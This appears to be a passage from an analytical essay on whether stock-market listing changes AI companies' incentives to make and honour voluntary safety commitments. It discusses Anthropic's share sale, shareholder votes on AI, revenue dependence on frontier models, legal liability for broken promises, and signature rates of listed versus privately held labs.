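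Anthropic's share sale is at most weak evidence on whether investors pay less for a company with public benefit status, as Axios had suggested some might. Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range, and they closed 17% higher on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were clearly willing to buy a company with this structure, but nobody knows what they would have paid for the same company without it.

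### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders of a listed firm can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. The vote normally doesn't bind the directors, but strong support can embarrass them. Investors in a privately held lab can complain in private, and the public never learns how many of them wanted a change.

Three early proposals asked for reports on the risks of AI:

- At Microsoft's meeting in December 2023, about 21% of votes supported a report on misinformation from generative AI.
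- At Apple's meeting in February 2024, about 37% supported a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed.
- At Meta's meeting in May 2024, about 17% supported a report on misinformation from generative AI.

Meta's 17% figure understates support for the proposal among shareholders other than Zuckerberg. His shares carried about 61% of the votes, and the board opposed the proposal. If he voted against it, the 17% came from the remaining 39% or less of the votes cast, so at least two fifths of the other votes were in favour.

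All three proposals failed, and none included a request for capability thresholds or conditions for halting development. The votes are evidence that many investors want to know more about AI risks, but not that investors would support a costly pause. Investors who buy shares in an AI company after reading 93 pages of warnings may also be the least worried about the danger.

Under rules from 2020, a shareholder must hold shares for at least a year before filing a proposal, so investors who first bought Anthropic shares in the November offering cannot file one before November 2027.

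### How much revenue depends on frontier models

Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, Amazon from shopping and cloud computing, Microsoft from software and cloud computing, and Nvidia from chips. Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all of theirs from models. If a delay cost each company 20% of its revenue from frontier models, a lab that sells nothing else would lose 20% of its total revenue, while a company that gets 10% of its revenue from those models would lose 2%.

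This suggests that the large listed firms can pause more easily, but they don't necessarily have less reason to race. Google would not want a competitor's model to replace its search engine, and Nvidia sells more chips when every developer is training models.

The specialised labs are also taking on costs that continue during a pause. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Even at the third quarter's faster pace, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, though the company will pay them over many years. NDTV Profit notes that customers pay mostly for what they use while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave Anthropic short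 of cash.

Amodei argues that the listing makes Anthropic stronger and therefore better able to do the right thing. This argument has some merit. The company already had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and expected about $79 billion more from the offering, which would pay for a pause of some months. But Anthropic would still be under pressure to grow enough to meet its computing commitments. It also hopes to borrow, which would give lenders a reason to dislike delays.

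OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reports that business customers now provide most of its revenue, up from 30% in earlier periods. Businesses want a dependable supplier, so they may value a good safety record, but they would also be quick to complain if promised models arrived late.

### How far hiring depends on a reputation for safety

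The specialised labs probably need a reputation for safety more than the large listed firms do. Both compete for the same few researchers, but a large technology company can also offer stable jobs in many other fields. Staff at the specialised labs also seem to care more about safety. A larger share of them than of Google's staff signed the July letter on pacing AI. If Anthropic broke a safety promise, it could drive away people whom competitors would gladly hire.

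A listing changes this pressure in two ways. Employees who can sell their shares on an exchange can more easily afford to resign in protest than those whose wealth depends on the company's goodwill. But they can also see the share price every day, and a promise that delays a model may lower it. Anthropic has not been listed long enough to tell which effect matters more.

### Liability for broken promises

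A company that signs a voluntary framework and misleads people about it can violate American consumer-protection law, which applies to both listed and privately held companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Most states have similar laws.

The FTC has used this power against broken privacy promises. It accused Facebook, now Meta, of deceiving users about how the company shared their data, and imposed an order on it in 2012. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A first deception usually leads to an order rather than a large fine.

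A safety commitment is a harder case because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A business might well choose a supplier because the supplier tests its models carefully, but few people choose a chatbot because its developer has promised to stop training under certain conditions.

Investors can sue for fraud over sales of both private and listed shares, but listing considerably increases a company's risk of a lawsuit. To prove fraud, investors generally have to show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it knew this or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. Listed companies have far more investors, and courts can presume that all of them relied on a market price that reflected the false statement, which makes group lawsuits practical. A company is also liable for important errors in its prospectus,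 even if it did not intend to deceive anyone.

Listed firms can face charges for misleading investors about safety. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX.

Vague promises rarely lead to liability because courts assume no sensible investor relies on general statements of good intentions. A promise to publish a policy by a given date is much easier to test. A listed firm's lawyers will therefore press managers to keep any specific promises they have made, but will also advise them to make fewer.

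In Delaware, shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose, but normally only if they hold at least 2% of the shares between them. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's valuation of $2 trillion, 2% would be worth $40 billion, so listing has made such a suit possible for thousands of investors. But courts give directors wide discretion, and the people the purpose is meant to benefit can't sue unless they own shares.

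Other legal claims do not seem to depend on promises. Moran reports that advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

### The signatures split by ownership

Ten of the sixteen signatories of the White House commitments were listed when they signed. Eight of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments were listed, eleven were privately held, and one, the Technology Innovation Institute, was a government-backed research institute in Abu Dhabi. Four of the six Accord signatories were listed, including xAI through SpaceX. Of the ten companies that signed the Paris Call, only Microsoft was itself listed.

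These totals partly reflect which companies each host invited. A fairer comparison is how many of the thirteen North American and European companies that signed the Seoul commitments also signed each later text. In the table, a company owned by a listed parent counts as listed, so xAI changes groups in June 2026. Anthropic counts as privately held throughout. xAI's signature on one chapter of the EU Code counts as a signature.

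| Joint commitment | Listed firms | Privately held labs |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, 2025 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| All three together | 9 of 20 (45%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |

The privately held labs signed slightly more often overall, but the listed firms signed some texts more often. The private labs' largest lead is on the Paris Call, and they would lead by at least that much about 9% of the time if five signatures were assigned to these thirteen companies at random. Anthropic and OpenAI, both privately held when they signed, are the only companies to sign all five texts. Without them, the private labs' rate falls to 5 of 13, or 38%, below that of the listed firms.

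Listed and private companies did equally well on average at carrying out the White House commitments, with the ten listed signatories and the six private ones both averaging 53% in the scores that Wang and colleagues published. Among the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, six of the eight listed ones published the safety policy they had promised, compared with six of the eleven private ones. Three policies from each group contain capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment.

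Listed firms have a slightly better record on publishing, but this may be because they are larger, since the private signatories included what remained of Inflection AI.

### Why ownership can't be separated from the kind of business

In 2025, all six listed firms among these thirteen earned most of their money from something other than frontier models. The private companies sold mainly AI, with the partial exception of xAI, which had merged with the social network X. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from their shareholders, their kind of business, or their age and size.

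Statistical methods can't solve this problem because they need companies that differ in ownership but are otherwise similar. Researchers would want to compare a listed company that sells only frontier models with a private company that does the same, or Amazon with a private conglomerate. Zhipu and MiniMax are now listed and sell mainly AI, but they are Chinese, and the American and European texts were hardly designed for them.

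Comparing a company before and after it lists could help show the effect of listing, but xAI is a poor test because it joined a rocket company four months before the listing. Anthropic is a better one because its business and founders stayed the same. Two weeks after it began trading, it agreed to the dates for carrying out the Accord, but it had already signed the Accord as a private company. The first real test will be whether it accepts a new and demanding commitment. Even then, its founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so it would be a poor guide to companies whose ordinary shareholders can replace the managers.
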